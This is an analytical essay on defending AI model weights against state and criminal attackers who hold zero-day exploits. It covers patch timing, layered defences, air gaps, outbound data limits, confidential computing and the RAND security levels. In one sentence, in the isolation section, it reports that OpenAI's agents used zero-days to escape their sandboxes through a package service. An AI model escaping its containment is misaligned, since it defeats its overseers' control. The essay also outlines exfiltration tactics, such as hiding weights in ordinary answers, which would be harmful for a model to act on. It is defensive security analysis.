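The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit published flaws, gives much more alarming figures than VulnCheck's. Many well-known security specialists have signed its call to action. According to its *Methodology*, the median fell from 771 days for flaws with 2018 identifiers to zero for those from 2025. Taken alone, the 2025 figure would mean that patching is already too late for most exploited flaws. But Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response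 centre, got a median of 298 days.

| Source | How it groups flaws | Median time from publication or disclosure to exploitation | Exploited on or before that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock, 2025 | By the year in the flaw's CVE identifier | 0 days | 54% |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | By when evidence of exploitation first appeared | 80 days | 23% |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, November 2026 | All flaws with evidence of exploitation | 298 days, leaving out flaws exploited before disclosure | 3% of those whose order is clear |

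The grouping explains much of the gap. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw published in 2018, so the data include slow cases from that year, but a flaw published in 2026 can appear only if somebody exploited it within months. This effect is strong in VulnCheck's data, where attackers had used 23 percent of all 495 flaws by the day of publication. The share rises to 33 percent among flaws exploited within a year and to 61 percent among those exploited within 31 days, for which the median time from publication to exploitation is zero days. The Clock's figure for the first months of 2026, based on 44 flaws, is 68 percent.

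WithSecure, another security company, argues that attacks on old flaws reflect how secure software used to be, and that newer flaws are better evidence of how secure it is now. That is a good reason to group flaws by publication year, but a fair comparison would give each year's flaws the same length of time to be exploited.

The choice of date can also inflate zero-day counts. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that the site measures from when a flaw's CVE entry is published, which can be long after the flaw became public. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw and issues a patch on 1 March, attackers first use it on 10 March, and the CVE entry appears on 15 March. The site would count the flaw as a zero-day, although a company that patched within a week was safe. It also counts any flaw exploited on the day of publication as a zero-day. Jericho found 320 zero-days for 2024 on the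 site but 89 in VulnDB, the commercial database he works on. He has an interest in the comparison, but Google's count of 78 for that year is close to VulnDB's. VulnCheck also measures from the CVE entry, so its 23 percent may be somewhat too high as well.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's figures err in the other direction. For 2,401 of the 3,756 flaws with an exploitation date, that date is just the day a catalogue listed the flaw. The US government's catalogue opened in November 2021 with 287 flaws, some of which attackers had been using for years. The researchers excluded such mass listings from their medians, but an ordinary listing can also be late. In an earlier run, they found that 40 percent of their exploitation dates were actually the dates when exploit code was published. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. They also found a dated patch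 for only 15.7 percent of the exploited flaws, so the 13-day figure used above is based on a minority of cases.

In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested the Clock's trend against the European Union's vulnerability database, where the median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to five for those published in 2023. This is weaker support than it seems. He acknowledges that 99.8 percent of the records also appear in the US catalogue, and he too grouped flaws by publication year. He also notes that most of the decline came before AI agents could do this kind of work.

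Attackers are probably getting faster, but by much less than the Clock's medians suggest. None of these measures captures how long a flaw was known privately before it became public. Zero Day Clock warns that it tracks only publicly visible exploits and that private or state exploits may exist earlier. If a state used a flaw for five years without anyone noticing, all three datasets would list it as a late attacker or omit it.

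### The US government's three-day deadline

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, ordering federal civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws first. Inside Privacy reports that CISA cited the growing number of flaws found with AI and how quickly attackers use them.

An agency answers four yes-or-no questions about each flaw: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. The answers determine the deadline. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the options as three days with a forensic check, three days, 14 days, 60 days, or the next major upgrade. According to the security company Tenable, the strictest deadline applies to any flaw in the catalogue that gives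 attackers total control, even if the system isn't exposed to the internet.

In the forensic check, the agency looks for signs that somebody has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. A spy who used the flaw as a zero-day may by then have stolen passwords or installed other ways to return.

The directive doesn't bind private companies, though CISA urges them to follow it. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) adds that agencies must review their contracts with firms that run their systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. An AI developer that sells its models to agencies as a cloud service may therefore have to follow those rules.

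For the worst flaws, a three-day deadline is much stricter than RAND's SL2 benchmark. But the strictest deadline depends on CISA knowing that attackers are using the flaw, and its catalogue is very incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its own bait machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A patching deadline also can't help until a patch exists.

### Flaws that outlast their patches

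Some flaws remain usable after the vendor issues a patch, which may block one way of triggering the flaw but miss another. Mayoral-Vilches cites an early test on the CyberGym benchmark in which AI agents found 18 old patches that had not completely fixed the flaws they addressed.

Flaws in hardware are harder to remove. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program can work out secrets from them. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks work this way. Software updates can make these attacks more difficult, but the prediction is part of the processor's design. Researchers have kept finding related flaws, including a batch in August 2023. RAND is uncertain how widely attackers have used these flaws.

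Old protocols cause a similar problem. Before two computers communicate securely, they agree on which version of a protocol to use, and many programs still accept outdated versions so that old devices can connect. In a *downgrade attack*, the attacker interferes with this negotiation to make both sides use an old version with a known flaw. The vendor could end support for the old version, but customers with old devices would complain at once, while the security benefit is hard to see. A company can switch off old versions on its own systems without waiting for the vendor.

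Vendors can also delay fixing a flaw because the fix would make software slower. An attack called BREACH exploits the way web compression interacts with encryption. According to RAND, vendors took years to patch it comprehensively, partly because the remedy made websites much less efficient. A company can remain exposed to such flaws for years, however quickly it installs updates.

### Patches that show attackers the flaw

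Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old and new versions of the program and studying the lines that changed. In the earlier mail server example, the new version would contain an added check on the length of the sender's name, and a competent attacker would immediately try a longer name on servers without the update.

Patches for open-source software are public, often before anyone announces the flaw. One study that Mayoral-Vilches cites found a median of 36 days between the patch and the disclosure. During that time, attackers can read the patch, while most users have no reason to hurry to install it. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes an AI system that writes exploits from the patch alone, and finds that the patch is often the only information available. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) examines how well AI agents can do the same for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating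 system that AI developers' servers run.

A flaw is much easier to exploit when the attacker knows where to look. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87 percent of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7 percent without them. Current models are far more capable and need less help, but a patch still shows them where the flaw is, so they don't have to search for it.

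When flaws in the programming language PHP became public on 21 October 2026, some website operators took their sites offline because they decided they couldn't patch before attackers struck. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026) quotes a security executive who says AI has cut the time needed to build an exploit from weeks or months to hours. Daniel Stenberg of curl is less worried, because he finds that many of the flaws AI discovers are hard to exploit.

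A patch puts a company that is slow to install it in more danger than before, because many attackers now know about a flaw that perhaps only one agency knew about. Vendors would still be wrong to hold patches back, since that would leave everyone open to whoever already has the exploit.

### If vendors fix flaws on a large scale

A serious objection is that the 1 percent result assumes flaws stay secret for years. If vendors use AI to find and fix most of the flaws that attackers hold, that period will shrink, and installing patches faster will matter more. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told Reuters that clearing out long-hidden flaws could eventually benefit the industry, though he expects "busy months ahead".

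However, the same cut in installation time, from 30 days to three, would halve the total exposure only if flaws stayed secret for an average of 11 days. Even with regular AI scanning, as in the earlier example, that average is 1.7 years.

Vendors would also have to find the particular flaws that attackers hold, and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones. Somebody would then have to write the patches, but maintainers have so far marked only a small fraction of Project Glasswing's reported findings as fixed. Finally, customers would have to install every patch.

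Qualys, which sells software for managing security flaws, analysed over a billion records of fixes from 10,000 organisations over four years. The number of critical flaws rose 6.5-fold, and a larger share remained open after seven days and after 30 days. For 88 percent of the 52 prominent flaws it tracked, organisations took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to exploit it. Qualys benefits from making manual patching look hopeless, and flaws become prominent partly because attackers exploit them quickly, but the growing backlog is plausible.

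A backlog of fixes prolongs exposure. Suppose a company can test and install 100 fixes a month, and the number arriving rises from 100 to 145, in line with the 45 percent growth that VulnCheck found in published flaws. After six months, 270 fixes are waiting. If the company handles them in order of arrival, a new one waits 81 days before anyone starts on it. Flaws now stay private for less time, but the longer wait for installation offsets part of that gain.

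The queue of fixes is less of a problem when one update contains many of them. Firefox 150, for example, included 271. The burden is heaviest for servers and specialised products, where each update may need separate testing or interrupt a training run.

When companies have too many fixes to install, most start with flaws that attackers are known to use. That is sensible against criminals but works badly against a state's stockpile. If a vendor finds a flaw that an intelligence agency has been using in secret, the fix looks like an ordinary one because nobody else knows about the attacks. Under a system like CISA's, it could wait 60 days or until the next major upgrade, and the agency's exploit would keep working until then. An AI developer worried about states would have to install nearly every fix quickly on the systems that lead to its weights, which is practical only if those systems run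 little software.

### Which attackers patching stops

RAND's feasibility scores, which run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), allow a rough estimate. If a company installed every patch at once, attackers could no longer use flaws that already have one. They would have to fall back on the best of RAND's other routes through software flaws:

| Attacker | Score for flaws with a patch | Best score among the remaining routes |
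|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 3 | 2 |
| OC2, lone professionals | 4 | 2 |
| OC3, criminal syndicates and insiders | 4 | 4 |
| OC4, standard state operations | 5 | 5 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 5 | 5 |

Patching therefore stops most amateurs and many lone professionals, though AI bug hunting has probably made the 2s too low. These attackers will increasingly build n-day exploits within hours of a patch, so a company will have to patch faster to keep the same protection.

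The score for criminal syndicates doesn't change, because the best of them can buy or find a zero-day. Patching still stops the weaker groups in this class, as well as an insider who depends on public exploits to gain more privileges. It also forces a capable syndicate to spend a large part of its budget on a zero-day that may not work.

States can get in whether or not the company patches. But if it patches slowly, they can use a public exploit without risking a zero-day. Hundreds of other groups use the same exploit, which makes the attack hard to trace. Against a fully patched company, they need a stolen password, some other route, or a zero-day, which they may lose by using it.

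## Defences that assume some flaws are unknown

A company can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, but it can arrange its systems so that a few unknown flaws are not enough to reach the weights. Most defences of this kind force a thief to use more exploits. A hard limit on how fast data can leave the servers may be the most valuable, because it still works even if every exploit succeeds.

### The arithmetic of layers

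The numbers in this example are assumptions. An AI developer and its suppliers use 100 relevant products, and the path from the internet to the weights crosses three of them: a firewall, a login service and a server's operating system. An attacker holds *K* exploits, each for one of the 100 products, picked at random. The chance that the attacker can open any given layer is

1 − 0.99^*K*.

With two exploits, the chance of opening any given layer is about 2 percent. If the layers are independent, the chance of opening all three is that cubed, or about 0.000008. The true chance is zero, because two exploits can't open three different products, but the approximation is good for larger numbers of exploits. With 50 exploits, the chance is 39 percent for each layer and about 6 percent for the whole path. If ten separate paths lead to the weights, the chance that at least one is open is then 47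 percent.

This fits RAND's claim that an attacker with 50 zero-days poses a different problem from an attacker with two. Its benchmarks call for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed. For an attacker with 50 exploits, the same formula gives:

| Layers on each path | One path | Ten separate paths |
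|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 16% | 82% |
| 3 (the example) | 6% | 47% |
| 4 (SL4) | 2.4% | 22% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Real attackers choose which exploits to look for, so one who knows which three products are on the path needs only three exploits. Ablon and Bogart's interviewees usually took two weeks to three months for each flaw. At that rate, one person could search three products in six weeks to nine months, and a standard state operation has 100 people and a year. Against such an attacker, extra layers mostly add cost and delay. Secrecy about the defences helps a little, and at SL4 RAND asks developers to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive.

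Layers may also share software. If all three run the same operating system, one exploit may open them all, raising the chance of an attacker getting through a single path from 6 percent to 39 percent.

On the other hand, each exploit may set off an alarm. If each has a 20 percent chance of doing so, even an attacker with an exploit for every layer has only a 51 percent chance of getting through three layers unnoticed, and a 17 percent chance of getting through eight.

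### Fewer products and interfaces

The simplest way to improve these odds is to remove software. Cutting the number of paths from ten to two lowers the attacker's chance in the three-layer example from 47 percent to 12 percent. RAND quotes the vulnerability researcher Mark Dowd as saying that for a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that anything an attacker can reach will eventually prove to have a flaw.

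At SL4, devices with sensitive access run stripped-down operating systems and only programs that have passed a security review. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review, so a developer would have to work hard to secure them or write its own.

The company also has to restrict what its own staff can ask the servers to do. If a function returns even one weight at a time, an attacker can call it billions of times and collect them all. An interface for ordinary use can instead accept only text and return only the model's answer. At SL4, requests from outside pass through specialised hardware that supports a few simple operations and can't run arbitrary code.

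Allowing access to the weights through only one interface makes researchers' work harder, because much of the software they use to debug models or study their internal workings needs full access. The defence fails if that interface has a flaw, but the security team has only a small amount of code to check.

### Isolated networks

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker can't send it an exploit from outside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for an AI developer. It is a first draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort across the industry. Researchers would do all their work on the protected models inside an air-gapped network, which could span several sites. Within it, smaller "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave would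 sit in a single building, with no network link to any other enclave.

These defences would severely restrict both staff and training. Staff could work only from specially built rooms without phones or wireless devices. A training run spread over several sites might become impossible, because the computers would have to exchange large amounts of data on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some forms of training might work with one such exchange a day, but call this speculative.

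Isolation also has exceptions that attackers look for. Isolated systems still need software updates and training data, and a disk used to bring them in can carry an exploit. Stuxnet reached Iranian machines that were not on the internet. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate area for automatic and human checks, but they concede that no current method reliably detects malicious content from a sophisticated adversary. The package service in OpenAI's sandboxes was such an exception, and OpenAI's agents used zero-days to get out through it.

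### Limits on outbound data

A frontier model's weights fill a terabyte or more, and an ordinary link of ten gigabits a second could carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Most work with a model produces far less data than its weights contain, so a developer can slow the outbound connection until copying the weights would take years.

In RAND's example for SL3, approved staff can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. A terabyte would take

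1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2.5 million hours,

or about 285 years. (The text equates this limit with roughly 100 bits a second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is about 890.)

A thief may not need to copy the full model. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only four bits, so if the original uses 16, a usable copy of a terabyte model is 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. The table applies three of RAND's limits to a terabyte model.

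| Limit | Full copy | 4-bit copy | A quarter of the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3 example) | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |
| 5 percent of the weights a year (SL4 example) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, isolated network) | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |

SL5, the strictest level, has the loosest transfer limit. But several people must approve each transfer at SL5, and each storage device can hold at most 1 percent of the weights, so a thief would have to deceive the reviewers many times. RAND also advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The SL4 limit would then be 5 gigabytes a year, and a thief would need more than 12 years to extract even the smallest copy in the table.

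If a program enforces the limit on data transfer, an attacker can use a zero-day in that program to lift it. From SL4 up, the benchmark requires hardware to enforce the limit, such as a low-capacity cable, which an attacker can't make faster even by controlling every computer in the building.

An attacker can try to get around a limit on outgoing data. A second copy of the weights may be stored somewhere without a limit, or an insider may carry the weights out on a disk. If several servers have separate limits, an attacker who controls ten of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only while models are much larger than the output the servers have to send. If small models become dangerous, it will stop being useful.

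Researchers would have to work within a small output quota, for example by summarising their results before sending them out. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts over whether this is practical. Some thought limits were extremely useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both sides may be right about different uses. A researcher can probably work with a few megabytes a day. But a server that answers customers at 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, sends out 126 gigabytes a year, more than twice what the SL4 limit allows for a terabyte model. An attacker who controlled that server could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

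Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on the rate of outbound traffic in May 2025. Its systems monitor for unusual outbound traffic and can block it. The company expects to lower the permitted rate over time, until an intruder would find it very hard to copy the weights before being detected.

### Encrypting the weights in use

Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. On an ordinary server, an attacker with full control of the operating system can read the decrypted weights. *Confidential computing* decrypts them inside a protected area of the chip, which holds the key and blocks access from the rest of the machine. This area runs only approved code and can prove to another computer which code it is running. An attacker could then no longer reach the weights using only flaws in the operating system, in drivers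 or in the software that separates virtual machines.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production in 2024. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which takes the same idea further, ranked eighth.

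Current chips still have gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could undermine both. Chip makers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, and no current product stops an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, removes the dependence on the main processor, but a feature like this takes years to reach a commercial chip, and developers have to ask for it while the chip is being designed.

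The approved code may have a flaw, so an exploit against an inference server inside the protected area could still make the server send out the weights. RAND therefore wants that code to be unable to output anything except the model's answers. Researchers can't simply change a program and run it again, because each new version needs approval.

### Memory-safe and verified code

A *memory-safe* programming language, such as Rust, would have prevented the flaw in the mail server example, because it automatically checks that data fits into the memory reserved for it and stops the program if it doesn't. This removes a class of flaws, including many that let attackers run their own code.

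In *formal verification*, an engineer states precisely what a program or chip must do, then proves mathematically that it does so for every possible input. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. RAND requires it only at SL5, and only for the hardware on which the security of the weights depends.

Both methods reduce the number of flaws, so they work even against an attacker who picks the right products to search. They suit small components that rarely change, such as the gate between a weight server and the rest of the network. They are poorly suited to training code, because researchers change it constantly and each change could invalidate the proof.

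A proof covers only what the engineer thought to specify. If the design gives the wrong person access, a program verified against it will too. The criminal zero-day that Google attributed to AI in May 2026 was a logic error of this type, and a memory-safe language would not have prevented it. Programs written in memory-safe languages also often rely on older libraries and drivers that lack this protection.

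### Components from different suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues require every link between two sites to pass through two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different supplier. They take this from the NSA's "Rule of Two". An attacker then needs a flaw in each device. In the example with 50 exploits, an attacker has a 16 percent chance of breaking both, compared with 39 percent for one device or for two of the same model.

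Using two different products helps only if the attacker has to get past both. If half of a company's staff use one brand of laptop and half use another, an exploit for either brand gets the attacker in, and an attacker with the same 50 exploits has a 63 percent chance of having one for at least one of the brands. Two devices with different labels may also contain the same chip or encryption library, so a single flaw defeats both.

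The direct burden on researchers is small, but the security team has twice as many products to configure and update. This complexity can lead to mistakes, according to the American government standard that the draft builds on.

### Monitoring of behaviour

Antivirus programs traditionally look for known attacks, while behavioural monitoring looks for what an intruder does after the exploit has worked, such as logging in at odd hours or sending far more data than usual. The defender therefore doesn't have to know about the flaw.

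At SL4, RAND wants every communication with the weight servers to match one of a small number of well-understood uses. Any other communication raises an alert until somebody can explain it. The servers send their logs through a one-way hardware link so that an intruder can't erase them. A lab can also leave a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to look, with an alarm that goes off when someone opens it. Many of the experts thought such traps were ineffective. However, Anthropic (2023), whose Responsible Scaling Policy links its safeguards to what its models can do, later put fake weights on its list of planned measures.

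Monitoring takes away some of researchers' privacy and freedom, since an unusual experiment can look like an attack. It fails against an intruder who moves slowly and imitates normal work, or who has a zero-day for the monitoring software. It also fails if nobody understands the alerts, as happened at OpenAI for several weeks in 2026. Anthropic (2026) hopes AI can help with this. By January 2027 it wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI models search them for intruders and suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI models.

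### RAND's benchmarks for SL3 to SL5

Each level includes everything required by the levels below it. The measures that bear most directly on zero-days, apart from the number of layers, are these:

| Level | Systems | Security staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Weights in a few central places, on machines with no other use; restricted interfaces; critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems | At least two dozen people or 5 percent of all employees, whichever is more; an elite outside team that attacks the system with access to its code |
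| SL4 | Physically separate weight servers; hardware limits on all outbound data; confidential computing when available; only reviewed programs | About 100 people, including at least ten with experience of state-level attacks and a significant number who can find zero-days in widely used products |
| SL5 | An isolated network or special hardware modules for the weights; software only from the developer itself or extremely reliable sources | A dedicated team that searches for zero-days in the developer's own systems |

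The searchers at SL4 and SL5 attack the problem from the other end, by shrinking the attacker's stock of working exploits.

In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was still out of reach and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to get there. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and no developer has publicly tested one against a real operation of that kind.

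### The plan to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants to give AI developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer that had prepared could switch to it within six months. In *Security*, a talk given two months after the founding, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people. By March 2026, its technical side alone had 100 people, and security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

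The draft concentrates on defences that take years to obtain, such as shielded buildings and chips with the right security features, since a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even two encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a leading state, or whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

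Money is another obstacle. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people other than the developer, so a company has too little commercial reason to pay for the highest level of security. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme. The top-ranked priority in the survey was a government strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, rather than a technical defence. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations.

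### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has published unusually detailed security goals, which show how far a developer's promises can fall short of SL5. It first applied its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, to the model Claude Opus 4. The standard included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods and no novel attack chains, so it didn't cover a state that had prepared a chain of zero-days for use against Anthropic.

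Until that month, the only insiders the policy excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all insiders whom a state has compromised and to all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The change also affects defence against outsiders, because an intruder who takes over such an employee's laptop with a zero-day can do much of what the employee can do, and measures against a dishonest employee would also hinder that intruder.

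Before 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some promises make sense only if competitors match them, since a developer that stops alone would fall behind. Some measures, including one defined by a RAND security level, now depend on what other companies do. The new security goals are public, but Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments".

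As of October 2026, the company aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It says its current protections should stop most attempts to steal the weights, but that it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

### Whether isolation is worth its cost

The main objection to strict isolation is that AI companies earn their money by letting the public use their models. RAND assumes that frontier models have to be available online, and exempts production use from its requirement for a completely isolated network. But a thief needs only one copy, so if the research copy is behind an air gap while the same weights run on customer-facing servers, the thief will target those servers, and isolation will have slowed the researchers for little benefit.

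Thiergart and colleagues answer that developers may soon not offer their most valuable models to the public, because a developer whose AI systems do most of its research would gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Isolation also makes sense for a new model in the months before its release, when a theft would give away the largest lead.

In May 2026, after initial discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. But by October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run real workloads there to measure the loss of productivity. It now plans to run models for inference in isolated environments "in the near future", though these may allow more connections than an SL5 network would. It had not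 given physical security the same attention.

How much productivity a developer can give up depends partly on its rivals. A company may lose its lead if it accepts slower research and its competitors don't, but it may also lose that lead overnight if a state copies its best model. Isolating the weights disrupts research less than isolating the ideas behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that protecting know-how at the highest levels means restricting researchers' travel and conversations.

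The case for isolation is therefore strong for models that a developer uses only internally, but weak for those it already serves to the public. For the latter, RAND proposes hardware modules that could answer requests but never release the weights, though in 2024 it knew of no working example. Without such modules, a developer that sells access to its best model has to leave at least one path from the internet to a machine that holds the weights.
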